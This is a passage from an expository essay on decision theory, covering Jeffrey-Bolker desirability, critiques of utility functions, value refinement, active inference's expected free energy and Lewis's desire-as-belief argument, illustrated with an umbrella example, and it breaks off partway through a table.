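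The first is averaging. If A and B are incompatible and a person prefers A to B, then "A or B" must rank between them. For example, someone who would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty Museum should rank visiting one or the other between the two. A person who is indifferent between A and B must also be indifferent between each of them and "A or B". *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley, 2006) gives the rationale that a prospect can be no better than the best way it could come true and no worse than the worst way.

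Averaging resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixing lotteries, but Broome points out that it is much weaker. Lotteries can be mixed in any proportion, whereas the person's existing probabilities for A and B fix the proportions in "A or B". The theory also does without Savage's sure-thing principle, which is plausible only if the states do not depend on the act. *Decision Theory* gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. Quitting changes the probabilities of the possible lengths of the smoker's life, so Savage could not use these as the states, though they are the natural choice. He would need different states, such as how the smoker's body tends to react to smoking. Jeffrey's theory can describe the problem as the smoker sees it, because it weights each lifespan by its probability given the act.

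The second condition, impartiality, lets us test whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose exactly one guest is coming to dinner. The host would be equally happy to see either of two cousins, Ann and Ben, with a desirability of 50 each, and would prefer an old friend, Clara, with a desirability of 80. Ann has a probability of 0.2, and Ben and Clara 0.1 each. Then "Ann or Clara" has a desirability of (0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 80) / 0.3 = 60, while "Ben or Clara" has a desirability of 65. The host prefers the second because Ben is less likely than Ann, so Clara is more likely to be the guest given "Ben or Clara" than given "Ann or Clara". If the cousins were equally likely, the host would be indifferent between the two. Impartiality requires that if two propositions pass this test with one choice of third proposition, they pass it with every other choice.

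This condition serves the same purpose as Savage's fourth postulate, under which the size of a prize does not affect which event a person chooses to bet on. Broome notes that it has the same weakness. The test makes sense only if people already value propositions by probability-weighted averages, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove.

Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk in Jeffrey's honor, was less charitable to his own axiom and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". The talk also explains exactly what impartiality adds. Averaging alone guarantees a quantity that depends on a proposition and on a level of desirability x, and measures how far the proposition falls short of that level. The proposition's desirability is the level at which the shortfall is zero. With impartiality, the shortfall has the simple form

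x × P(A) − V(A),

where V is the probability-times-desirability measure from the last column of the table. For rain it is 0.3x − 10.5, which is zero when x = 35. As x increases, the shortfall grows at a constant rate of 0.3, which is the probability of rain. Without impartiality the rate could vary with x, so no single number would have to serve as the probability. Impartiality is therefore what separates beliefs from desires here, much as Savage's third and fourth postulates do in his theory.

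The full theorem also needs preferences that are complete, free of cycles and continuous, and propositions that form a Boolean algebra, i.e. a collection that contains "not A" and "A or B" whenever it contains A and B. Bolker proved that when all these conditions hold, there are a probability measure P and a second measure V, which may take negative values, that together represent the person's preferences. The desirability of A is V(A)/P(A), and the person likes A at least as much as B exactly when A's desirability is at least as high as B's.

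The algebra must also be complete, meaning that "or" can join infinitely many propositions, and atomless, meaning that every proposition except a contradiction can be divided into more specific ones. Broome illustrates atomlessness with Savage's own example of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer may or may not get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely cramp and drowning are.

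If this process never ends, then nothing is a consequence in Savage's sense, because nothing has a value independent of all beliefs. Even the desirability of 80 for a dry day with an umbrella is an average that allows for the chance of leaving the umbrella on the bus. Every desire therefore depends partly on beliefs, although desirabilities do not reduce to probabilities. Broome applies this to a proposal in economics that public policy should respect what people want but not what they believe about probabilities. The proposal requires outcomes that people value independently of their beliefs, and Bolker's axioms rule these out. Broome considers this a strong objection but not a conclusive one, since complete possible worlds might be such outcomes.

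Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that it needs no gambles. Savage's theory requires preferences about impossible acts, such as making tomorrow's weather depend on a coin toss. In Jeffrey's theory, a person who considers "A or B" keeps their actual beliefs about how the world works. The disadvantage is that preferences determine the probabilities uniquely only in special cases.

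Bradley's unified theory offers a way to recover the unique probabilities that Jeffrey's theory does not provide. It adds conditional prospects, such as a picnic if it is dry and a film if it rains, to Jeffrey's propositions. Savage's formula applies to the conditionals and Jeffrey's to propositions joined by "or", so each theory covers part of a larger one. Bradley's theory excludes some of Savage's impossible acts. For example, it treats getting caught in the rain if it is dry as a contradiction and leaves it out of the ranking. But a person must still have preferences about prospects in which the weather depends on a coin toss, and these are much like the gambles Jeffrey was glad to do without.

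One can also skip the theorem and take the desirability axiom as basic, together with the axioms of probability. Meacham and Weisberg's objection to Savage gives some reason to do this, since Bolker's theorem, like Savage's, shows only that a certain description fits a person's preferences.

### Richness and austerity

In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) make the most direct recent case for preferring this framework to Savage's. They start from the idea that an agent is part of the physical world and subject to the same laws as everything else. A model of the agent's point of view should then contain every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about the agent (richness), and leave out whatever the agent is certain cannot happen (austerity).

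Savage's theory fails the first requirement because it assigns no probabilities to the agent's acts, and the second because it requires preferences about impossible acts. Jeffrey's theory meets the first by treating acts as propositions, and the second because averaging excludes propositions with zero probability. If B had zero probability, "A or B" would be exactly as desirable as A, but averaging requires its desirability to lie between those of A and B.

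Herrmann and colleagues stress that they are defending a framework, not a rule for choosing. Both evidential and causal decision theorists can use it, and causal decision theorists would change how probabilities respond to an act.

A drawback of this richness is that Jeffrey's agents, as *Decision Theory* describes them, assess their options from something like a third-person perspective, which is odd if the model is supposed to represent how things look to someone deciding. One critic in the discussion under the post also argued that Savage's theory could be made rich by stretching the meanings of "state", "action" and "consequence". They would have to stretch a lot, because Savage's states have to leave open which act the agent will choose.

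Austerity is harder to accept. Suppose the person is certain to follow the best umbrella policy. Leaving the umbrella at home after a bad forecast then has probability zero, so its desirability is undefined and they cannot compare it with taking the umbrella. Yet the policy is best because of that comparison, 22.6 for leaving the umbrella against 72.3 for taking it. An influence diagram avoids the problem because its decision node needs no probabilities.

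A defense of austerity in the same discussion uses the example of someone who must choose between two rooms, one of which contains $100. They pick the empty one, then say they should have picked the other. On this account, the remark is useful because of what it implies for similar choices in the future, not because the past could have been different. This explains why people who face repeated choices think about what they did not do, but it does not help someone who is already certain what they will do and wants to know whether it is right. An agent who is never completely certain of an act before performing it avoids this problem, but that is an extra assumption about the agent.

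Zero probability causes two other difficulties. If a physical constant can be any real number in some range, each exact value may have a probability of zero, even though one of them must be correct. An atomless algebra deals with this by containing propositions about ranges of values but none about exact ones. Broome raises the second difficulty, that a theory ranking the same propositions for several people has to assume they all consider the same things impossible.

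### Values without complete worlds

The framework also allows an agent to have desires without a utility for every complete way the world could be. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) uses this to criticize a view it calls reductive utility. On that view, an agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, its preferences come from a utility function on them, and a computer program could calculate the utility of any configuration as precisely as we like.

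The last requirement excludes some preferences that seem easy to understand. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. We can write each possible history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the push and 0 everywhere else. A program reading the string can output 10 when it reaches the 1. But it can't stop after any number of zeros and output −10, because a 1 might still follow, so the utility function is not computable.

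In Jeffrey's framework, the agent only has to evaluate propositions such as "I have not pushed the button so far", never an infinite history. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never push the button, 1/4 that it will push it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is then zero. After one day without a push, the probability that it will ever push the button falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to about −3.3. After two days, the probability is 1/5 and the expected utility is −6. Since pushing the button is worth 10 at any time, the agent pushes it right away.

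Demski's other reason is that an agent can care about beauty without knowing how beauty depends on quarks. A utility function on physical configurations would have to contain a way of detecting beauty in arrangements of quarks. It would also need replacing if physicists turned out to be wrong about quarks, a difficulty known as the ontology problem. If desirability attaches directly to propositions, they can mention both beauty and quarks without treating either as more fundamental.

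Vanessa Kosoy, in a review posted under the essay, agrees that the ontology problem is real but finds the case for Jeffrey's framework weak. Kosoy says a solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their desirability, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves well. Kosoy also argues that giving up utility functions is unnecessary. The theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism keeps them but replaces ordinary expectations with ones that allow for uncertainty that no single probability distribution can represent. An agent can then define its utility in everyday terms and later learn microscopic physics as a more detailed model of the same everyday things.

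Kosoy's objection to the button argument is more damaging. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random on the first day, and the agent pushes the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. We can calculate the probability of a push on day n by running programs for n steps. But the probability that the button is ever pushed is the probability that a random program eventually stops, which no program can compute. Demski's agent could evaluate its situation only because its initial probabilities were convenient. Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs such preferences, because an agent that has them may have no best policy. For example, if each day's delay brought a small benefit but never pushing the button was the worst outcome, it would always be better to push the button a day later.

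Demski replied that a theory of rational preference should not exclude preferences people might have, and that an agent without a best policy could aim to limit its losses. As for the ontology problem, people move between very different ways of describing what they value, such as those of economists and hippies, and may never finish reconciling them. Kosoy saw no reason to expect a theory of ideal agents to reconcile these descriptions, and would treat human preferences as something that changes over time and has to be learned.

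In a later comment, Demski called the essay's contrast a "false dichotomy" that had combined separate points. The points about defining belief and desire on propositions still hold after Kosoy's review. With them, a model need not start from complete worlds, which is an advantage when modelling agents with limited knowledge. But the framework does not specify where an agent's desirabilities come from, and they can still be impossible to calculate.

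### Refining one's values

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses the same freedom to model agents that think harder about what they want. The agent starts with a coarse set of options, each with a utility, and can "refine" an option by dividing it into versions it had not considered. For example, our umbrella owner might notice that taking the umbrella, which has a utility of 77, could mean taking the large one or the folding one.

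The agent does not know in advance what it will think of the two versions, but it has beliefs about this. London and Mohseni make two main assumptions about these beliefs. The first, the Refinement Reflection Principle, is that the current utility of an option equals the utility the agent expects to assign to it after refinement. If u1 and u2 are the utilities the agent will give the two versions, and p1 and p2 their probabilities, then

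U(option now) = expected value of (p1 × u1 + p2 × u2) / (p1 + p2).

The second assumption is that the agent is uncertain about the outcome and assigns probability zero to the two versions being exactly equal in value.

They prove that refining one of the currently best options then has a strictly positive expected value. After refining, the agent can choose the better version, so it gets at least the larger of u1 and u2. The larger of two unequal numbers is greater than their weighted average, and by the first assumption the expected value of that average is what the option was worth before. In a simplified case, suppose the person expects one umbrella to be worth 82 and the other 72, but doesn't yet know which is which and would be equally likely to take either. The average is 77, but after thinking it over they can pick the better one and get 82.

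This resembles the value of information, which is never negative when the information is free. Refinement must also be free, and the decision to refine must not itself be evidence about anything. When each refinement has a fixed cost and the gains shrink towards zero, London and Mohseni show that the agent should keep refining only while the next expected gain covers the cost. This partly answers Savage's open question of how much detail a small world should contain.

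The theorem also depends on the agent being able to choose between the refined versions. Dividing "take the umbrella" into "take it and it rains" and "take it and it stays dry" gives two propositions with different utilities but no gain, because the agent cannot choose whether it rains. The first assumption also excludes people who expect reflection to make them value something less but do not yet value it less.

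It is less clear that the theorem is about values. In London and Mohseni's main example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. They may have discovered what each of them values, but they could equally have discovered something about their options, since the arborist may have wanted seeds all along and not thought of separating the orange into parts.

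London and Mohseni argue that refinement is more than learning facts because it also helps in strategic situations, where extra information can do harm. They consider a two-player game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and show that if one player refines an option, both can expect to do better in the best equilibrium of the new game. This result assumes that what the refinement reveals about each player's payoffs is independent of what it reveals about the other's. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which makes it almost certain that the players' interests are no longer exactly opposed. The assumption would be false for chess or poker, as London and Mohseni acknowledge, because the rules keep the players' interests opposed however finely they describe their moves.

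## Preferences as prior probabilities: active inference

Jeffrey attached probability and desirability to the same propositions, but he still needed both. Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, is an attempt to use probabilities alone. In this theory, an agent's goals are outcomes that it expects to bring about. A thirsty person expects to drink, and drinks because that makes the expectation come true. If the theory is right, a model of an agent can replace utilities with prior probabilities that are high for the outcomes the agent wants.

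### Prediction error

Active inference is closely related to predictive processing, a family of theories according to which the brain predicts what the senses are about to register and compares the prediction with the signals that arrive. The mismatch is called the prediction error. As Dewhurst explains in *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, the brain can reduce this error by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. Someone who expects a cup on the table and finds none can change their mind about the cup or go and get one. Simple movements are supposed to work the same way. To lift an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until those sensations arrive.

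Whether the prediction or the world changes depends on precision, i.e. the weight of the prediction relative to the incoming evidence. An imprecise prediction gives way to the evidence. A very precise one stays as it is, so only action can remove the error. (The robot with the firm handshake had a single parameter that did the same job.)

The mathematical version of the theory uses surprise. The surprise of an observation o is −ln P(o), where P(o) is the probability of o in the agent's model. In the umbrella model, a bad forecast has a probability of 0.31 and therefore a surprise of 1.17. Surprise is often too hard to calculate, because an observation may have very many possible causes. The theory therefore has agents minimise an upper bound on it, the variational free energy. A definition equivalent to the one that Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) give in *A tale of two densities*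 is

F = −ln P(o) + D[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)].

Here Q(s) is what the agent currently believes about the hidden state s, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

D[Q ‖ P] = Σ Q(x) × ln(Q(x) / P(x)).

The divergence is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose a person hears a bad forecast but still gives rain a probability of 0.3. Their free energy is 1.68. If they update to 0.77, as Bayes' rule requires, it falls to 1.17. No further change in belief can lower it, because the remaining free energy is the surprise of the forecast itself. An agent can reduce that surprise only by influencing what it observes.

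### The dark room problem

Avoiding prediction errors seems like a bad rule for choosing actions. An agent that wants only to avoid them could find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing would ever happen that it had not predicted. People and animals instead play, explore and go out to look for food.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) presents the puzzle as a three-way dialogue, in which Friston speaks as a physicist, Thornton as an information theorist and Clark as a philosopher. Friston answers that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its sensations. Suppose an agent expects to see darkness 1% of the time and each of nine other scenes 11% of the time. In a dark room, its surprise stays at 4.6 although nothing changes. Outside, where it sees the nine scenes in turn, its surprise is 2.2. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and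 free energy minimization* (2013), the problem is just a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". Friston adds that some animals live in caves, and that evolution has given them models in which they expect darkness.

Thornton, the information theorist, suspects that this is circular. He imagines going to a football match and finding the players running around the edge of the pitch. He could reduce his surprise by deciding he is at an athletics meeting, but this helps only if he already had the right model of such events. Surprise reduction cannot explain where the right model comes from if it depends on having one. If agents may have any model, the hypothesis becomes true by definition, and if they have none, they should go to the dark room.

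Friston accepts that there is a tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where creatures exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. The philosopher Andy Clark is more sympathetic to the theory than Thornton but worries that it rules out too little, since it is compatible with a huge range of creatures and ways of life.

Friston explains desires in terms of the agent's expectations. The agent leaves the dark room because it expects food and daylight. To play the role of desires, these expectations must persist despite contrary evidence. An agent that updated its model in the ordinary way would, after enough time in the dark, come to expect darkness and have no reason to leave. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, argues that the solutions proposed within predictive coding either do not fit the evidence or require calculations that no brain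 could carry out.

### Stubborn predictions

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that researchers have answered this problem with two different theories without noticing the difference. In one, which they call optimistic predictive processing, agents have predictions of favorable outcomes, such as a full stomach or a body temperature of about 37°C, with such high precision that evidence cannot revise them. As an agent in the dark room gets hungry, its prediction of a full stomach produces a growing error. It cannot give up the prediction, so it has to leave the room and eat.

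"Stubborn" may be a better word for the agent than "optimistic." *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) contains the objection that an agent that sought out dark rooms would be acting on the same kind of expectation, although wanting to sit in the dark is not optimistic.

To act well in a cold place without food, the agent must keep expecting warmth and food, so its model of its surroundings has to be systematically wrong. Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, explain that the same state cannot also provide an accurate belief, because giving more weight to a prediction means giving less weight to the evidence against it. A single state therefore cannot both track where a person's hand is now and set the goal of closing it around a mug. Active inference deals with this by having agents suspend the perception of their own movements until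 the prediction comes true. But people correct a reaching movement midway when something unexpectedly disturbs it, which suggests that they perceive where the hand is while wanting it to be somewhere else.

Addiction raises a similar difficulty. Yon and colleagues point out that people can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. A theory with separate beliefs and desires can describe this easily.

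Klein's second objection, in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), concerns learning. He starts from Lewis's remark that any values can go with any credences. Suppose an agent drinks because it predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". The prediction can cause drinking only if the agent cannot revise it. Otherwise, a long thirst without water would be evidence that the prediction is false. But if the agent learns that the water is contaminated, it should stop predicting that it will drink, so the prediction must also be revisable.

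One could build in an exception for contaminated water, but the agent would then need others for water that belongs to someone else, water it is saving for a journey, and so on for every situation it might encounter. According to Junker and colleagues, Klein finds it implausible that our predictions are so complicated. If beliefs and desires are separate, the agent can change what it wants to drink without changing its other beliefs.

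Clark replies to such objections that desires are themselves predictions, which differ in form and in how far ahead they look. The agent predicts what it would observe if it acted a certain way, and the precision of the prediction determines how strongly it motivates the agent. An agent that learns of the contamination could then lower the precision of "I drink water" without giving up the prediction altogether.

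This is more flexible than a long list of exceptions, but something has to set the precision. If the agent adjusts it to suit what it wants, the account still relies on desires. If Bayesian updating sets it, a long period of thirst could lower it too. Junker and colleagues conclude that Clark's reply relies heavily on precision, which seems right.

They also object that a stubborn predictor could not choose between two equally attractive options, like the proverbial donkey between two bales of hay, because its predictions of eating each one would be equally precise. This is a less convincing argument for desires, because expected utility theory does not break ties either, and an agent of either kind could toss a coin.

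### Scoring policies by expected free energy

The other theory, which Junker and colleagues call preference predictive processing, goes back to work that Friston and several colleagues published in 2015. Its agents plan. They consider a number of policies, predict what they would observe under each one, and compare these predictions with the observations they prefer. The usual models store the necessary information in three tables, or matrices:

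| Matrix | What it contains | In the umbrella example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The probability of each observation in each hidden state | A bad forecast has a probability of 0.8 if rain is coming and 0.1 if not |
| B | The probability of each next state, given the current state and the policy | Taking the umbrella changes whether the person has one, but not the weather |
| C | The preferred outcomes, as a probability distribution over observations | Staying dry without an umbrella has a high probability |

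A and B together form a belief network with a place for the agent's choices. The new element, C, is a prior preference, meaning a probability distribution that serves as a goal.

The score of a policy π is its expected free energy, G. For a single future step, *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula that we can write as

G(π) = D[Q(o | π) ‖ C(o)] + Σ Q(s | π) × H[P(o | s)],

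and an agent that plans several steps ahead adds up the scores for all of them. Lower scores are better.

The first term, risk, is the divergence between the observations the agent predicts under the policy and the ones it prefers. The second, ambiguity, is how uncertain the agent would be about its observations even if it knew the hidden state. (H is entropy, or average surprise.) Looking out of the window has no ambiguity if the view always reveals the weather. Listening to the forecast has an ambiguity of 0.38 because the forecaster is sometimes wrong.

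The agent then infers its own choice of policy. It assigns each policy a probability proportional to e^(−G), where G is the policy's expected free energy, so policies with lower G are more probable. In a sense, the agent acts by predicting that it will do whatever best satisfies C.

To apply this to the umbrella problem, we need to turn the utilities into a distribution. One way is to set ln C equal to the utility divided by 10, minus a constant (here 10.17) that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

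| Outcome | Utility | C |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, no umbrella | 100 | 0.844 |
| Dry, umbrella | 80 | 0.114 |
| Rain, umbrella | 70 | 0.042 |
| Rain, no umbrella | 0 | 0.00004 |

Suppose the person has not heard a forecast but will see the outcome clearly, so there is no ambiguity and only risk matters. The definition of divergence gives

risk = −Σ Q(o) × ln C(o) − H[Q(o)].

If the person takes the umbrella, the average of ln C is 77/10 − 10.17 = −2.47. The entropy of the outcome is 0.61, because the probability of rain is 0.3 and the probability of dry weather is 0.7. The risk is therefore 2.47 − 0.61 = 1.86. If they leave it at home, the average is 70/10 − 10.17 = −3.17, the entropy is the same, and the risk is 2.56. Taking the umbrella has the lower risk, so minimizing risk leads to the same choice as maximizing expected utility. The difference in risk, 0.7, is the difference in expected utility,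 7, divided by 10.

### Where the two scores disagree

The agreement depends on the two options having the same entropy. Suppose there are two outcomes, and C gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A policy that produces them in exactly these proportions has a risk of 0, the lowest possible. A policy that guarantees the better outcome has a risk of −ln 0.6 = 0.51. An agent that minimises expected free energy should therefore prefer the mixture. But if ln C is a utility function, the guaranteed outcome has an expected utility of −0.51 and the mixture −0.67, so an agent that maximises expected utility should take the guarantee.

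The same thing happens with the umbrella. Tossing a fair coin to decide whether to take it has an expected utility of 73.5, which is worse than the 77 for always taking it. But the coin toss adds 0.69 to the entropy, and the risk falls to 1.52, lower than that of either definite choice. A person who minimizes expected free energy would therefore rather toss the coin than take the umbrella, if the coin toss is one of the policies under consideration.

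The result also depends on the number 10. If we had set ln C equal to the utility itself, minus a constant, the loss of 3.5 in expected utility would have outweighed the entropy and the person would have taken the umbrella. The unit of utility is arbitrary in expected utility theory, so changing it never changes a choice, but in active inference it determines how much a gain in utility counts relative to a gain in entropy.

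It is easier to see why entropy counts in the agent's favor if we rearrange the formula. *Planning and navigation as active inference* (2018) divides the (negative) expected free energy into the information that the agent expects to gain and the average of ln C. For an agent that already knows A and B, this gives

G(π) = −(expected information gain about hidden states) − Σ Q(o | π) × ln C(o).

This form gives another answer to the dark room problem. A dark room has no ambiguity, since it looks black whatever happens elsewhere. It also provides no information, so an agent that does not prefer darkness has a reason to leave. *Curious Inferences*, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, gave this answer in 2020 to the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone, who had revived the problem. It argues that an agent that wants to avoid surprises over the long run has to learn about the world now, even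 if its prediction errors increase for a while.

Sun and Firestone had objected that people also ride rollercoasters and read poetry, which do not seem useful as exploration. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain these activities in detail. They regard the free energy principle, the general claim that organisms minimise free energy, as a framework for generating testable hypotheses, not as a hypothesis itself.

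Curiosity of this kind differs from the value of information. In the umbrella problem, a forecast that was right only 60% of the time had no value to the person, because they would take the umbrella whatever the forecast was. An agent using expected free energy would still expect an information gain of 0.017 from it. With our choice of C, the agent values this gain as much as 0.17 units of utility, even if it never makes another decision about the weather. Collecting information without a specific use in mind may be a good habit in an unfamiliar environment, where facts often turn out to be useful later, but curiosity is an extra motive that the umbrella owner's utilities did not include.

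### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

The choice of C matters a great deal. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, December 2025) compared four versions. Its simulated agents had to cross a grid of nine squares from the top left corner to the bottom right. They always knew where they were but had to learn what each movement did. Each attempt, or episode, had five time steps, just enough for the four moves required. With four options for each move, there were 256 policies, six of which led to the goal.

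An agent with hard preferences gave nearly all the probability in C to a single square. An agent with soft preferences spread the probability over several squares according to their distance from the target. The preferences could also be "shaped", so that C specified a different target square at each step, marking out a route to the goal. Without shaping, the same C applied at every step. Torresan and his colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

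| Preferences | How the agents did |
|---|---|
| Hard, shaped | All ten reached the goal in every episode from the 8th onward |
| Soft, shaped | Slower to learn, and some still failed occasionally after episode 17 |
| Soft, unshaped | A sharp drop in success around episode 50, then a recovery; at the goal 15% of the time |
| Hard, unshaped | A smaller drop around episode 50; at the goal 14.2% of the time |

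An agent could reach the goal only on the last of the five steps, so the highest possible figure in the last two rows is 20%. After the drop, at least 60% of the unshaped agents succeeded in most episodes. Without shaping, agents with soft preferences did only slightly better than those with hard ones, and with ten agents of each kind the difference may be due to chance. Shaping had a much clearer advantage, which is unsurprising because the shaped agents were given the route.

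The unshaped agents also came to rate some policies that failed above policies that succeeded, for the same reason as in the coin example. Suppose C gives the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight 0.01. An agent that is certain it will be on one particular wrong square has a risk of 4.6. An agent that considers all nine squares equally likely has a risk of only 1.9.

A successful policy spends its first three moves on squares that are certainly not the goal. Its total risk is 3 × 4.6 for those moves plus 0.08 for the last one, or about 13.9. An unfamiliar policy, with four steps of complete uncertainty, has a total risk of only 7.6, so it scores better even though the agent has no reason to think it leads to the goal. If C follows the successful route instead, each of the successful policy's four steps has a risk of 0.08, and its total falls to 0.32.

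Two features of Torresan and colleagues' agents limited the damage in the experiment. First, the agents also took into account how well each policy fitted what they had observed, which counted against unfamiliar policies. Second, for each move, they added up the probabilities of all the policies that recommended it, then made the move with the highest total. The six good policies could therefore together outweigh a bad one that was more probable than any of them individually.

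The attraction of unfamiliar policies also helped agents learn where those policies led, because they tried them. The unshaped agents eventually discovered all six routes to the goal, while those with hard, shaped preferences learned one route and kept to it. The unshaped agents might therefore cope better if a route were blocked, but the experiment did not test this.

Torresan and colleagues conclude that choosing C is in effect the same task as designing a reward function in reinforcement learning, where agents learn to maximise a numerical reward. Hard preferences correspond to rare rewards, soft preferences to frequent ones, and shaping preferences to shaping rewards. They also cite a proof by Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues that, for problems with a limited number of steps, a recursive form of planning with expected free energy maximises reward. Active inference does not produce the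 goal, though it may still be a good way to combine a goal with curiosity.

### Whether C is a belief or a desire

Supporters of active inference have often said that it does away with desires. Yon and colleagues quote several such statements, including a claim that there is "no essential difference" between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions. This picture of the mind, without goals, drives or rewards, is known as the "desert landscape".

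Junker and colleagues reply with an example. An agent's C matrix gives a high probability to seeing red and a low one to seeing blue, but the agent explores its surroundings and finds only blue. It records this in its A matrix and correctly expects to see blue wherever it goes, while C does not change. The agent therefore believes that it lives in a blue world but wants to see red. Its preferred outcomes behave as desires are supposed to, because they guide its choice of policy and evidence about the environment does not revise them.

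In the umbrella example, the person believes that the probability of dry weather is 0.7, but C gives it a probability of 0.96. The two numbers are consistent because C encodes the person's preferences rather than their beliefs about the weather. A bad forecast reduces their belief in dry weather to 0.23 but leaves C at 0.96, just as it left the utility table unchanged.

This also makes Klein's example easy to handle. The agent's C matrix can favor being healthy and not being thirsty. When the agent learns that the water is contaminated, it updates B so that drinking the water leads to illness. The policy of drinking it then scores worse, and the agent looks for something else to drink without changing its preferences or needing a list of exceptions.

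In a leading textbook, Friston, Thomas Parr and Giovanni Pezzulo instead write that an agent that uses expected free energy has an implicit prior belief that it will realize its preferences, and that this belief replaces the notion of value. But "belief" in this literature is a technical term for any probability distribution over a set of states. Junker and colleagues point out that calling C a belief in this sense does not settle its direction of fit, which depends on how the rest of the model uses it.

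Others who work on active inference agree that it has room for desires. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer argued in 2022 that some terms in the formula for expected free energy play the role that ordinary psychology gives to desires, so describing an organism in terms of free energy is compatible with saying that it wants things. In *Active Inference*, a 2026 proposal for measuring agency in AI systems, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues go further and say that the theory "explicitly preserves" the classical structure of beliefs and desires. Friston, the theory's founder, is a co-author, so he no longer seems committed to the desert landscape.

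Whether the free energy principle rules out desires depends on how we read the claim that everything that survives must minimise free energy and nothing else. Junker and colleagues distinguish two readings. If the principle describes the mechanism by which organisms survive, it might leave no room for desires. If it means only that we can describe any self-organising system as if it minimised free energy, it applies to rocks and drops of oil as well as to people, and does not specify what mechanisms they contain. The second reading is easier to defend, but it gives no reason to deny that some of these systems have desires.

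The attempt to eliminate desires could succeed only if agents learned C the way they learn everything else. In 2021, Noor Sajid and colleagues built agents that learn C this way. The agents first explore, then come to prefer the outcomes they observe most often. Junker and colleagues compare such an agent to a visitor in an Italian village with one restaurant, who orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, and concludes that spaghetti is their favorite. In Sajid and colleagues' simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles.

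One bite can be enough to show us that we dislike a food, and we may tire of a dish because we have had it so often, so real preferences don't simply track what we are used to. If C follows the same evidence as A and B, an agent will come to want whatever it is used to, and it will be hard to explain how it could live in a blue world and still want red. Giving C its own learning rule allows such wants, but the agent then has desires as well as beliefs.

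## Desires as beliefs about what is good: Lewis's argument

Active inference was an attempt to turn desires into predictions. A different proposal turns them into beliefs about value, so that a rational person wants something exactly as much as they believe it would be good. David Lewis wrote this as an equation, the desire-as-belief thesis:

Des(A) = P(G),

where G is the proposition that A would be good. Someone who is 60% sure that A would be good should therefore desire A to degree 0.6. Lewis proved that the thesis conflicts with Bayesian decision theory, and philosophers still disagree about what the proof shows.

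### Why someone would hold the thesis

Lewis was answering the opponent from the case of the two job candidates. If a belief about what is good can motivate a voter on its own, it plays the role of a desire in decision theory, and the equation gives the strength of that desire. The equation requires a scale on which something certain to be good has desirability 1 and something certain not to be good has desirability 0. For now, it also treats all good things as equally good.

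The thesis matters to Humeans as well as their opponents. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, point out that "good" could mean "would satisfy my considered desires". A Humean could then accept the thesis as a requirement of rationality, without thinking that beliefs alone ever motivate anyone. If Lewis is right, even a perfectly rational person can't keep their desires in line with their beliefs about what will satisfy those desires, which would be surprising on any view of ethics.

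In *Absolute value as belief* (2010), Steven Daskal agrees with Ruth Weintraub that no sensible anti-Humean would endorse Lewis's formulation. Williams, in *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010), finds this argument unhelpful. He considers Lewis's formulation the most natural first attempt to express anti-Humean ideas in terms of probabilities and desirabilities, so he sees its failure as a problem for anyone who wants to connect the two.

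### The proof

Suppose the voter has not yet heard who got the job. Let A be the proposition that the disagreeable candidate got it, and G the proposition that this would be good. The simplest version of Lewis's proof, from a second paper in 1996, starts by assuming that the voter satisfies the thesis now and would still satisfy it after learning A. If Des_A stands for the voter's desirabilities after learning A, then

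Des_A(A) = P(G | A).

Lewis also assumes invariance, the principle that learning A does not change the desirability of A:

Des_A(A) = Des(A).

Jeffrey's averages seem to support this, since their weights are probabilities given A, and learning A leaves those as they were. Since the thesis also says that Des(A) = P(G), it follows that

P(G | A) = P(G).

The news that the candidate got the job must therefore leave the voter exactly as confident as before that this would be good. A voter's beliefs might happen to have this property. The trouble is that they must keep it through every rational change of belief. Suppose they start out like this:

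| | Good (G) | Not good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate got the job (A) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Candidate did not | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

P(G) is 0.6, and P(G | A) is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Then a colleague who knows the result, and is an excellent judge of philosophers, remarks that either the disagreeable candidate got the job or it would have been good if they had. This is the proposition "A or G". It rules out the bottom right cell, and conditionalization divides the other three by 0.8:

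| | Good (G) | Not good | Total |
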